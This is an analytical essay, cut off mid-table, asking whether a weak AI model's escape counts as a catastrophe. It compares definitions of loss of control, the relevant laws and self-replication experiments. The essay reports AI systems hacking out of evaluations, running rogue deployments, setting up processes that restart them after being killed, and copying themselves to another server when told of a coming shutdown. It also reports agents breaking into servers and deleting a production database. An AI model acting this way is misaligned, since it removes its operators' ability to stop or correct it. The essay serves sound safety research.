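# Should escape by a weak AI model count as a catastrophe?

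## Escape, persistence and the endpoint of a threat model

Safety researchers say an AI system has escaped when it acts or runs beyond the limits its operators set, without their permission. There is disagreement about how bad this is in itself. One view is that an escaped system nobody can shut down is already a catastrophe, whatever it does next. Another is that an escape is a catastrophe only if the system is capable of great harm, and that a weak system's escape is a security problem.

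Suppose a company finds an agent (a language model with tools for running programs and using websites) on a rented cloud server. The agent's model is small, and nobody at the company authorised the rental. Engineers cancel the agent's passwords, but it keeps running because the server holds its own copy of the model and the agent earns enough from odd coding jobs to pay the rent. It has harmed nobody. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on an earlier choice about where the analysis of such events should stop.

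### Where the analysis stops

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. Its endpoint is the event at which the analyst stops the account and counts the harm as having happened. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the general activity risk modelling and reserves "threat modelling" for cases with an adversary who means to cause harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the same distinction because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. The narrower term may not fit the agent on the rented server, since perhaps nobody intended harm, but people who discuss escape still say "threat model".

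Under the usual definitions, a threat model extends to the damage itself. The glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a risk scenario as a sequence of causal steps from a hazard (the source of risk) to a harm (the realised adverse outcome). Meta's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could be sufficient to cause them. An analyst who ends a threat model before the damage therefore needs a reason, and the best-developed one comes from nuclear engineering.

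The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* divides the analysis of a reactor accident into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often accidents damage the reactor core. Level 2 estimates how often those accidents release radioactivity from the plant. Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries and land contamination. The NRC names damage to the fuel in the core as the outcome that analysts of power plants focus on preventing, even though a damaged core has not yet hurt anyone outside the plant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses core damage as its example of a "top event", the undesired event that an analyst fixes in advance and then traces back to its causes.

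Convenience explains part of this. Level 3 depends on wind, rainfall, evacuation and where people live, and *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, an introduction to the subject, notes that the lower levels are easier to complete. So the NRC set subsidiary goals that a designer can check without a Level 3 analysis: core damage less than once in 10,000 years per reactor, and a large early release less than once in 100,000. Core damage serves as a stand-in for later cancer deaths. The substitution is reasonable so long as analysts know roughly how often core damage makes people nearby ill.

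An escaped AI system might be the equivalent of the damaged core. The essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes a terminal catastrophe, the outcome people want to avoid, such as an AI amassing power or starting a war, from an instrumental catastrophe, an event that makes the terminal one likely and much harder to prevent. Its central example of an instrumental catastrophe is an AI running without its developer's safety measures. But the essay uses "catastrophe" on its own only for the terminal kind, and explicitly excludes an AI's escape from the datacentre. Its definition of an instrumental catastrophe also requires that a terminal catastrophe be likely after the event, which may not be true of the small agent on the rented server.

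### Four events that share a name

"Escape" can refer to at least four different events, and the most important difference between them is whether the AI system persists. A system persists if its operators have tried to stop it and failed, or would fail if they tried.

Journalists mostly use "escape" for actions that reach beyond a test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the models "hacked their way out", while OpenAI (2026) called it a security incident during model evaluation. Such a breakout need not involve persistence. While the model still runs on its developer's machines, the developer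 can end the episode by ending the test. The episode outlasts the test only if the model leaves a working copy of itself elsewhere.

Outsiders may be unable to tell which has happened. In September 2026 volunteers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On most of the newly found sites, they could read what the agents had posted but could not tell who was running the agents, so they could not tell whether the operator was able to shut them down.

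Copying the model's weights to outside computers is a more serious event. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file that contains them and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer's monitoring and account controls do not apply to the copy, and *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* adds that whoever runs it may train the safety behaviour out of it. Persistence begins only when the copy runs somewhere the developer cannot reach, and it lasts only while the computing is paid for.

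An AI system can also run without permission inside the developer's own datacentre. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term more broadly for any deployment without the safety measures, including those run by thieves or disloyal employees. METR's definition suits this question better because it excludes human culprits. Starting such a deployment may be easy. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* estimates that a model working with direct access to its own weights might need twenty lines of simple code. Keeping it running is harder, because the developer knows which datacentre it is in and can shut the whole datacentre down as a last resort.

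METR's findings for early 2026 support this. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and judged that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or made one that could withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. Such deployments would therefore have been escapes, but not persistent ones. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

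The least dramatic of the four events is an agent that its owner has forgotten. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents around the clock on isolated cloud machines and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher, who did not own the agents, asked two of them to relay each other's messages. The agents did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) before the owner stepped in. One agent also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. A separate request to monitor a file left two scripts running in endless loops. In each case the agent reported success and moved on.

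Nothing in that experiment persisted in the strict sense, because the owner could log in and end the processes. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a piece of design fiction, by contrast imagines agents that keep trading and replicating after their owners die or lose their keys. They run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can switch off, so they would be extremely persistent. It is much less clear that they would be unsanctioned, because their owners gave permission and never withdrew it.

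When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer stop people from running the model, but the copies they run have not escaped. The developer gave permission by publishing, and the person who runs a copy becomes its operator, sets its limits and can turn it off. If that person puts the model to bad use, that is misuse, as it is when someone deliberately turns an agent on a target. In *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, Mascellino (2026) reported that an agent built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek attacked a telecom company for two weeks after someone had removed its safeguards. That attack involved far more hostile activity than the case of the harmless agent on the rented server, but the attacking agent did not escape. An open model can still escape from the person running it by copying itself to machines that the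 person neither chose nor controls.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Much of the thinking about escaped models goes back to a capability that METR, until then called ARC Evals, set out to measure in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named it "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has it to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

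- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Autonomous replication alone is the narrower notion. It means that an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. An ordinary computer worm also copies itself, but it does not acquire the resources it needs to keep running or adapt when a defender blocks it.

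Kinniment and colleagues did not require the system to be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer's control. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after a leak or theft, when the system might have access to its weights and outsiders could train it further. A model might therefore escape without being able to support itself, or have that ability and never escape.

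Their reason for watching this capability also explains why escape came to look like a natural endpoint for the analysis. Once a system can multiply outside human control, testing what a single copy can do in an afternoon no longer shows how much harm the system could do. An evaluator also has to ask what thousands or millions of copies could accomplish over years, when some of them might train more advanced successors.

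The models of 2023 were far from being able to do this. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, all easier than surviving in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, told to obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email, researched a different person with the same name and based the email on that person's details. The researchers warned that these results did not provide good assurance about the next generation of models.

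### The two rules

Both rules concern unsanctioned persistent operation, in which an AI system runs without its operators' permission and they have failed to stop it or could not if they tried.

- **Any-escape rule:** every case of unsanctioned persistent operation counts as catastrophic, whatever the model can do.
- **Capability rule:** unsanctioned persistent operation counts as catastrophic only if the model exceeds a stated level of capability.

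The rules differ only on persistent, unsanctioned systems whose capability is at or below the stated level. If that level is set below the capability of the weakest existing model, the capability rule becomes the any-escape rule. The disagreement is therefore about whether the level should exclude anything, and if so, how much.

Despite its name, the any-escape rule does not count every escape. Both rules exclude a breakout that ends with the test and a rogue deployment that the developer can shut down on discovering it. Neither rule requires damage, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect around a tenth of the world's population.

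Both rules also leave persistence vague, because neither specifies how hard the operators must try to stop the agent. In the example of the rented server, cancelling the agent's passwords failed, but a call to the cloud provider might work. If the agent only has to survive one attempt, a weak model could qualify by luck. If it has to survive a determined effort, as in METR's test of robustness, it needs some skill, and the two rules will give different results less often.

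Existing scales of lost control omit the case in dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that rates such events by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. The scheme names three kinds of event: deviation (low on both), bounded loss of control (severe, but people can interrupt it) and strict loss of control (severe, and people cannot interrupt it). It has no name for an event that is persistent but mild, such as a harmless agent that nobody can switch off.

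### What an endpoint is for

Analysts put endpoints to several uses, and a rule that suits one of them can serve another badly.

The chance of great harm by this route is the chance of a persistent escape multiplied by the chance that such an escape leads to great harm. Reactor analysts can often stop at core damage because they know roughly what follows it. With AI models, what follows an escape may vary by orders of magnitude. Suppose a hundred weak models escape, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing great harm, and one strong model escapes with a 1 in 10 chance. Under the any-escape rule, there are 101 catastrophes, though the strong model accounts for about 99% of the expected harm. An analyst who uses that count has to report the chance of harm alongside it or restrict the count by capability.

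A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes that developers argue that, while their safety measures are in place, the AI will not directly cause a catastrophe and no rogue deployment will occur. A single rogue deployment therefore defeats the argument, whatever the escaped system does next. But the proposal applies only to models powerful enough to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe without safeguards. For a weaker model, the developer can simply argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe.

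Endpoints can also trigger a response. Jackson and colleagues discuss risk thresholds that would trigger deployment pauses or mandatory audits. Speed matters more than precision for this purpose, because responders may not know on the first day of an incident which model they are dealing with, and they cannot apply a rule that depends on the model's capability until they find out.

Reporting is less disruptive than a pause, so a regulator can require it for a wider range of incidents. New York's RAISE Act obliges large developers to report critical safety incidents, which need not be catastrophes under either rule. The September findings showed how much such a duty can matter. Axios reported that OpenAI had acknowledged agent activity on only one of the websites and was promising a framework for disclosing similar events. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers who documented the activity,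 thought the company should have reported it immediately.

Larsen also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read narrative forecast of how AI might develop, and told Axios that it had undersold how misaligned AI systems would be this early. That was one forecaster's judgment. A formal forecasting question, on which people stake a score or money, needs an event that two strangers would judge the same way. Under the any-escape rule, the judges would have to establish that nobody permitted the system to run and that its operators could not stop it. Under the capability rule, they would also have to measure what the model can do, possibly without access to it.

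## What makes an outcome catastrophic

Under both rules, an event can count as catastrophic even if it hurt nobody, which is not how most people use the word. Writers on AI risk use "catastrophic", and the related term "loss of control", in three senses, and whether a harmless escape counts depends on the sense.

An outcome is catastrophic in the damage sense if it has already done great harm, such as killing many people or destroying billions of dollars' worth of property. It is catastrophic in the recovery sense if people have lost control of something and cannot regain it without unacceptable losses. It is catastrophic in the stipulated sense if an analyst has chosen to end the analysis there and treat the event as a proxy for damage that may come later, as reactor engineers do with core damage.

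The agent on the rented server has harmed nobody, so it is not a catastrophe in the damage sense. Whether it is one in the recovery sense depends on how hard it is to regain control. If the cloud provider will switch off the server after a phone call, the developer can easily regain control. If the agent has put copies of itself on thousands of machines in many countries, removing them all might cost more than the developer could afford. In the stipulated sense, the escape is a catastrophe only if someone decides to count it as one, though evidence about what usually follows such escapes can show whether that decision is wise.

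*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering that separates losses from hazards. A loss is a real-world outcome that people want to prevent, and a hazard is a system state that can lead to one. According to the paper, loss of control is more commonly considered a hazard. On that view, someone who defines escape itself as the catastrophe is treating a hazard as a loss.

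Barrett and colleagues also report a rival view, which they credit to Gomez (2025), that losing control over an AI is a psychological harm and that people should prevent it whatever its other effects. If that is right, no escape is entirely harmless. But the psychological harm would have to be very large to make an escape catastrophic in the damage sense, and a small agent that does coding jobs seems unlikely to cause distress on that scale.

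### Whose control, and over what

Definitions of loss of control differ on what people lose. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize the literature for seldom explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A company may fail at a minor goal, such as stopping one agent, and still achieve the larger goals that the minor one served.

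Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that this has long been possible. On their account, a weak model's escape is a real loss of control because its operators want to stop it and cannot. But the loss is small and affects only a few people. They also point out that writers often imply, without making clear how, that losing control of an AI system leads to losing the ability to shape the world. The rule that any escape counts as a catastrophe depends on that step, which is especially doubtful for a weak model.

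Some definitions set a very low bar because a system's behaviour alone can meet them. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate risks from advanced AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope or subverting a shutdown mechanism. Only the definition's last item, on unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm to humanity. Read literally, the definition would cover a chatbot that answered in English after its user had asked for French. The agent on the rented server would meet it in several ways.

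In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control more strictly, as a state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert undesired and unintended outcomes. The chatbot does not meet this definition, because its user can close the window. An agent that nobody can stop meets it if its operator objects to what it is doing, even if the outcome is not serious.

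### Control that costs too much to regain

The most widely used definition is based on whether control can be recovered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

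The report's 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this left open whether a case counts as loss of control if people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

The 2026 definition does not mention damage or capability. Bengio and colleagues treat capability as one cause of a loss of control, which they think would require three things: a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. By that reasoning, a weak model's escape falls outside the definition because people could easily reverse it. If an escape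 proved extremely hard to reverse, the definition would cover it, however weak the model was.

Bengio and colleagues put no figure on "extremely costly". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts their definition as the basis for emergency planning and adds a rough scale. It has three classes, which depend on how much containment an incident merits:

- **Class 0** merits only local measures, up to the disruption of a single datacentre.
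- **Class 1** merits substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or cutting network connections.
- **Class 2** merits an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electric power.

The agent on the rented server would be in Class 0, if it belonged on the scale at all. Gruetzemacher writes that incidents in any class can be extremely costly to recover from, and that a Class 0 incident can do serious damage. One example is an agent that spreads malware through many previously unknown software flaws before its operators detect and terminate it. The class therefore indicates how drastic a response is justified, but only roughly how much harm the AI has done.

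Gruetzemacher also proposes that the threshold for each class of containment should be roughly proportional to the damage the containment would do. This is sensible, but it shows a problem with the definition. Suppose a harmless agent has spread so widely that only a national network shutdown would remove it. Regaining control would be extremely costly, so this counts as a loss of control. Yet nobody should order the shutdown, because it would do far more harm than the agent. The supposed catastrophe would be a nuisance that people reasonably tolerated. To exclude this case, an analyst has to compare the harm from regaining control with the harm from leaving the system alone, which depends on what the system might do.

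### Definitions that require harm or danger

Stix and colleagues start from harm. They reviewed 130 works on the risks of advanced AI and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then proposed the scheme that Uuk and colleagues describe, which runs from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control, such as human extinction.

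Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic losses. They based this on a 2011 assessment, led by the US Department of Homeland Security, of which hazards were serious enough to count as national-level events. They took its $1 billion threshold for a cyberattack on data and adjusted it for inflation. This was the highest economic threshold in the assessment, which used $100 million in direct losses for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The upper boundary is an existential catastrophe, for which they found no agreed figure. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the boundaries and four beyond the upper one. The least costly scenario cost about $30 billion, far above the lower boundary.

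A harmless escape falls far below the $1.4 billion threshold and so counts as a deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not regard as loss of control. They put two real incidents in the same category. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product without asking, though its user had only told it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues worry that calling such events loss of control would make people sceptical of the real danger.

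The classification works less well for an agent that is harmless but very hard to stop, because deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. The problem comes from how Stix and colleagues rated each scenario's severity and its persistence, meaning the difficulty of interrupting the harm. (An agent that keeps running against its operators' wishes is not persistent in this sense if it does no harm that anyone needs to interrupt.) They used the same estimate of economic cost for both ratings, so no scenario could score high on persistence and low on severity, which is the combination in dispute. They acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect proxy.

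A damage threshold has another weakness, which Stix and colleagues also acknowledge. People may lose control well before any damage appears, and some deviations may turn out to be early signs of something much worse. A test that requires $1.4 billion in losses will classify such events correctly only when it is too late to act. This is the best reason to adopt an earlier, stipulated endpoint, but it applies only to escapes that are likely to lead to great damage, and a weak model's escape may not be one of them.

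Other definitions require danger but not actual damage. Stix and colleagues quote a consensus statement from the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai, which describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control and pose catastrophic and existential risks. A weak model that nobody can stop fits only the first part of this description, because it does not pose those risks.

Jess Whittlestone and Hobbs, in a 2026 framework from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, use three conditions for loss of control, which Gruetzemacher lists as misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. A misaligned system tends to act against what people intend. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down, so the danger lies in a lack of corrigibility. An empowered system has the means to affect things that matter. The agent on the rented server resists correction,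 at least in effect, and it may be misaligned. But it has only a little money and one computer, so it is hardly empowered. If all three conditions are necessary, its escape is not a loss of control. Empowerment also differs from capability, because even a mediocre model would be empowered if it controlled a power station.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine their broad definition with a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, worrying behaviour has appeared in isolated incidents outside the laboratory. Level 4 is the first level to include measurable harm, and it also includes widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment, and three or more warning signs in a single case. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large-scale.

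These levels describe the state of the world rather than single events, but a single escape could affect which level applies. One harmless escape would normally support level 2. However, the agent on the rented server has acquired resources without permission and has arguably acted to preserve itself, which are two of the seven warning signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list. If it had also deceived its operators, it would show three of the signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not specify whether a case must have every feature of level 4 or only one, so it is unclear whether a harmless escape would reach that level.

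### What the law counts

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statute includes a model evading the control of its developer or user among the kinds of conduct that can lead to such an incident. Under this definition, escape can lead to a catastrophe, but an escape that doesn't cause harm on that scale is not a catastrophe.

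Developers must report a wider set of events, which the statute calls critical safety incidents. Stix and colleagues note that these include loss of control, but under the statute it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The same condition applies to the theft of a model's weights. The list also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

Only one kind of critical safety incident requires no harm: a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count. A harmless escape is therefore reportable if the model used deception to get out and, in doing so, demonstrated that increased risk. A harmless escape that involved no deception, such as one through an unsecured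 system, need not be reported. A weak model's escape would rarely qualify even if it did involve deception, because the model would seldom demonstrate an increased risk of 50 deaths.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that counted the escape of a model's weights as a safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, as long as it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments largely replaced these definitions with California's narrower ones, so a loss of control is now reportable on that ground only if it injures someone.

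The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its definition of loss of control, which Barrett and colleagues quote, covers the risk that people can no longer reliably steer a model, change it or turn it off. The possible sources it lists include self-replication and resistance to goal modification. The definition does not mention injury, and an agent that nobody can shut down seems to fit it exactly.

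Stix and colleagues argue against such a literal reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. A harmless agent on one server has no such impact. They also argue that the literature contains no concrete scenarios this minor, but this is weaker evidence because scenario writers tend to choose dramatic ones. The systemic risk argument is enough to exclude the single agent, though it would not clearly exclude one that was copying itself across European cloud providers.

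The Code is stricter about reporting. Providers must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights by the model itself or by others, and have five days to make an initial report. If a model copies its own weights to an outside computer, the provider should report it even if nothing else happens. This is the clearest case of a legal text that requires a report to the regulator for loss of control without injury, but the report does not establish that a catastrophe has occurred.

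All three texts also exclude many weak models. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, New York uses a similar test, and the safety chapter of the EU Code applies to providers of models with systemic risk. None of them would usually cover a small model that escaped. A model from a year or two earlier might be weak by current standards and still be covered, because the amount of computation used to train it stays the same when better models are released.

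The table applies each definition to an escape that has harmed nobody, by a model too weak to do great harm.

| Definition | What it requires | Is the weak model's escape covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Disobedience, action beyond intended scope or subverted shutdown, among others | Yes |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Operator unable to prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes | Yes, if the operator objects to the outcome |
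| Bengio and colleagues | Control extremely costly or impossible to regain | Only if the model has become very hard to remove |
| Gruetzemacher | The same, with three classes of response | Class 0 at most for a single agent |
| Stix and colleagues | About $1.4 billion in economic damage | No, it is a deviation |
| Whittlestone and Hobbs | Misalignment, lack of corrigibility, empowerment | Probably not, for lack of empowerment |
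| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Death or injury, or deception that reveals increased catastrophic risk | Rarely, and only for deception |
| RAISE Act as amended | Largely as in California | Rarely |
| EU Code, loss of control | Inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, as a systemic risk | Literally yes, but probably not in context |
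| EU Code, incident reporting | Includes self-exfiltration of weights, without injury | Yes, if the Code covers the model and it copied its weights out |

### Recovery cost as a separate test

The international report's definition depends on how hard it is to recover. Stix and colleagues also consider this in deciding where to draw their lines, since they ask how hard an event is to contain. The any-escape rule instead depends only on whether the model escapes, and the capability rule depends on how capable the model is.

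Gruetzemacher shows that a less capable AI system can be harder to recover from than a more capable one. For systems that actively work against human control, the framework considers both capability and entrenchment, meaning how deeply a system has embedded itself in infrastructure. A "nuisance rogue" resists shutdown but lacks the capability or access that would make it hard to contain. A very capable system that has just escaped may also be fairly easy to contain at first, because it still depends on computers that responders can identify. By contrast, a swarm of self-replicating agents of modest to moderate ability, spread over cloud servers and household devices, is difficult to eradicate even though no single agent is sophisticated.

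For a few days, then, it might be easier to recover control of one strong model than of many weak ones. The capability rule would not count a swarm whose agents were all below the stated level, unless it also considered what they could do together. The any-escape rule would count the swarm, but also a rogue model that was only a nuisance and had survived its operators' attempts to stop it. A rule based on how hard it is to recover control would count the swarm but not the nuisance.

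Capability still affects the cost. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices and leaves behind a program to restart it once the authorities relax their restrictions. Getting access to enough devices would take long-term planning and strong skills in hacking or persuasion, which a weak model lacks. Responders might still have to spend money checking that a weak model had not hidden itself this way, because they would not know at first how capable it was.

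Recovery cost also depends on circumstances unrelated to the AI. A hosting company that responds promptly to complaints can end an escape that would last for months at a company that ignores them. Two copies of the same model, doing the same work, could therefore be classified differently because they rented servers from different firms. The international report's definition also does not specify for whom the cost must be extreme. A clean-up that would bankrupt a start-up would be a tiny share of a national budget, so two people could agree on every fact about an escape, including its cost, and still disagree about whether control had been lost.

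## What makes an escaped model weak

The capability rule excuses escapes by weak models, but a model can be weak in several ways. Four abilities matter after an escape:

- getting out, which means acting or running beyond the limits that the operators set;
- staying in operation after the operators have tried to stop it;
- multiplying, which means setting up working copies on other computers without human help;
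- doing serious harm to people or property.

People who call an escaped model weak usually mean that it could not do serious harm, but sometimes they mean that it would not last. Both rules require the model to persist, so they give different results only for a model that can keep running but cannot do much harm. If no such model could exist, the dispute would not matter in practice.

### One ability without the others

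A model that leaves its sandbox, a closed environment for running software, still depends on its developer's computers if it has not copied its weights elsewhere. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real security flaws and left its sandbox, but did not copy its weights anywhere. A model with no skill at breaking out can also end up outside its developer's control if someone steals its weights.

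A model may also be good at keeping itself running without leaving its machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University told an agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-72B to prevent anyone from killing its process. The agent set up a background program to restart the process. When the researchers killed the process by hand, a new one started at once. They ran this test only once. They could still have ended the run by shutting down the whole machine, so the agent probably could not have survived a determined attempt to stop it.

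A model can help cause serious harm without escaping or being copied. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. A malicious person could misuse that help while the model stayed on its developer's servers. Models from the same period did poorly in the Institute's tests of whether they could keep access to a computer.

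Each of these abilities depends on the model's circumstances as well as on the model itself. A model that can break into a neglected server may fail against a well-maintained one. A skill that works this year may stop working once defenders fix the flaws it relies on, and a later version of the model may regain it. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 6% chance, ten independent attempts have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

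### Early experiments on copying

The first reports of an AI system making a complete copy of itself are now mainly of historical interest. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on two open models, Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They told each agent to replicate itself on the machine where it was already running, and counted a trial as successful if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10, and neither agent ever refused.

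The failures were often basic. In some trials the Llama agent did not realise that its copy needed a running language model, and started a dummy program instead. In another failed trial, an agent suspected a conflict between programs and killed the one running its own model, which shut the agent down too. That agent could not reliably keep itself running, even though it had roughly the skills needed to multiply.

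The 2025 study extended the test to 32 models, with ten trials each, and 11 models succeeded at least once. The best, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. Qwen2.5-14B, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 3 of 10. This time the agents had to copy themselves to a separate virtual machine, and the researchers gave them the login details for the service that supplied it. The agents had to work out the remaining steps, including what software was missing. Small models had 40 minutes and large ones had two hours.

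Success rates rose with general ability. The correlation with scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.69, and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. But 39 is a low score, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that considerably stronger models could complete only a few of the key steps in replication. Pan and colleagues think that those companies failed to bring out what their models could do. This would be an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with better prompting, tools or training. However, the companies set different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect.

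Pan and colleagues also tested the Qwen2.5-72B agent after removing software, blocking network ports or filling the disk at the destination. The agent got past all three obstacles, deleting existing files when the disk was full. In another scenario, they showed the agent a notice that its developers would soon shut it down and replace it, and asked it to try to keep the system running during the upgrade. It copied itself to another server. They present this as copying without explicit instructions, but the request came close to an instruction to copy itself.

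These experiments show that a model does not need to be very capable to multiply if somebody supplies the computer and the password. They show much less about the other abilities, because the agents did not have to break out of anything, pay for computing or deal with anyone trying to remove them.

### Testing the steps separately

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model needs to replicate itself. They cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying a model onto new computers and keeping access to them. Some tasks are ordinary, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider.

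The UK AI Security Institute reports results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best on the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep access to them.

An agent can do well on each stage separately and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. A real agent would also have to avoid detection throughout. The Institute therefore thought that the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, even though their scores had risen fast.

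Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", because they read the Fudan results as supporting it and RepliBench as counting against it. But the Fudan team tested a complete act of copying under easy conditions, while RepliBench tested a wider range of skills one at a time, so a model could do well at the first and badly at parts of the second. Uuk and colleagues also observed that neither project had shown sustained replication against realistic obstacles. Their review covers only studies they found up to August 2025, so it leaves out the most informative experiment so far.

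### Breaking in and copying in 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran that experiment. They combined two tasks that earlier researchers had tested separately. An agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, then install a working copy of a language model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. The researchers gave the agent one prompt, which named the target, and no further help.

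The open models copied themselves. Outsiders do not have the weights of Claude or GPT, so agents built on those models copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table shows how often each agent gained full control of the server and how often it then produced a working copy, excluding runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Full control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
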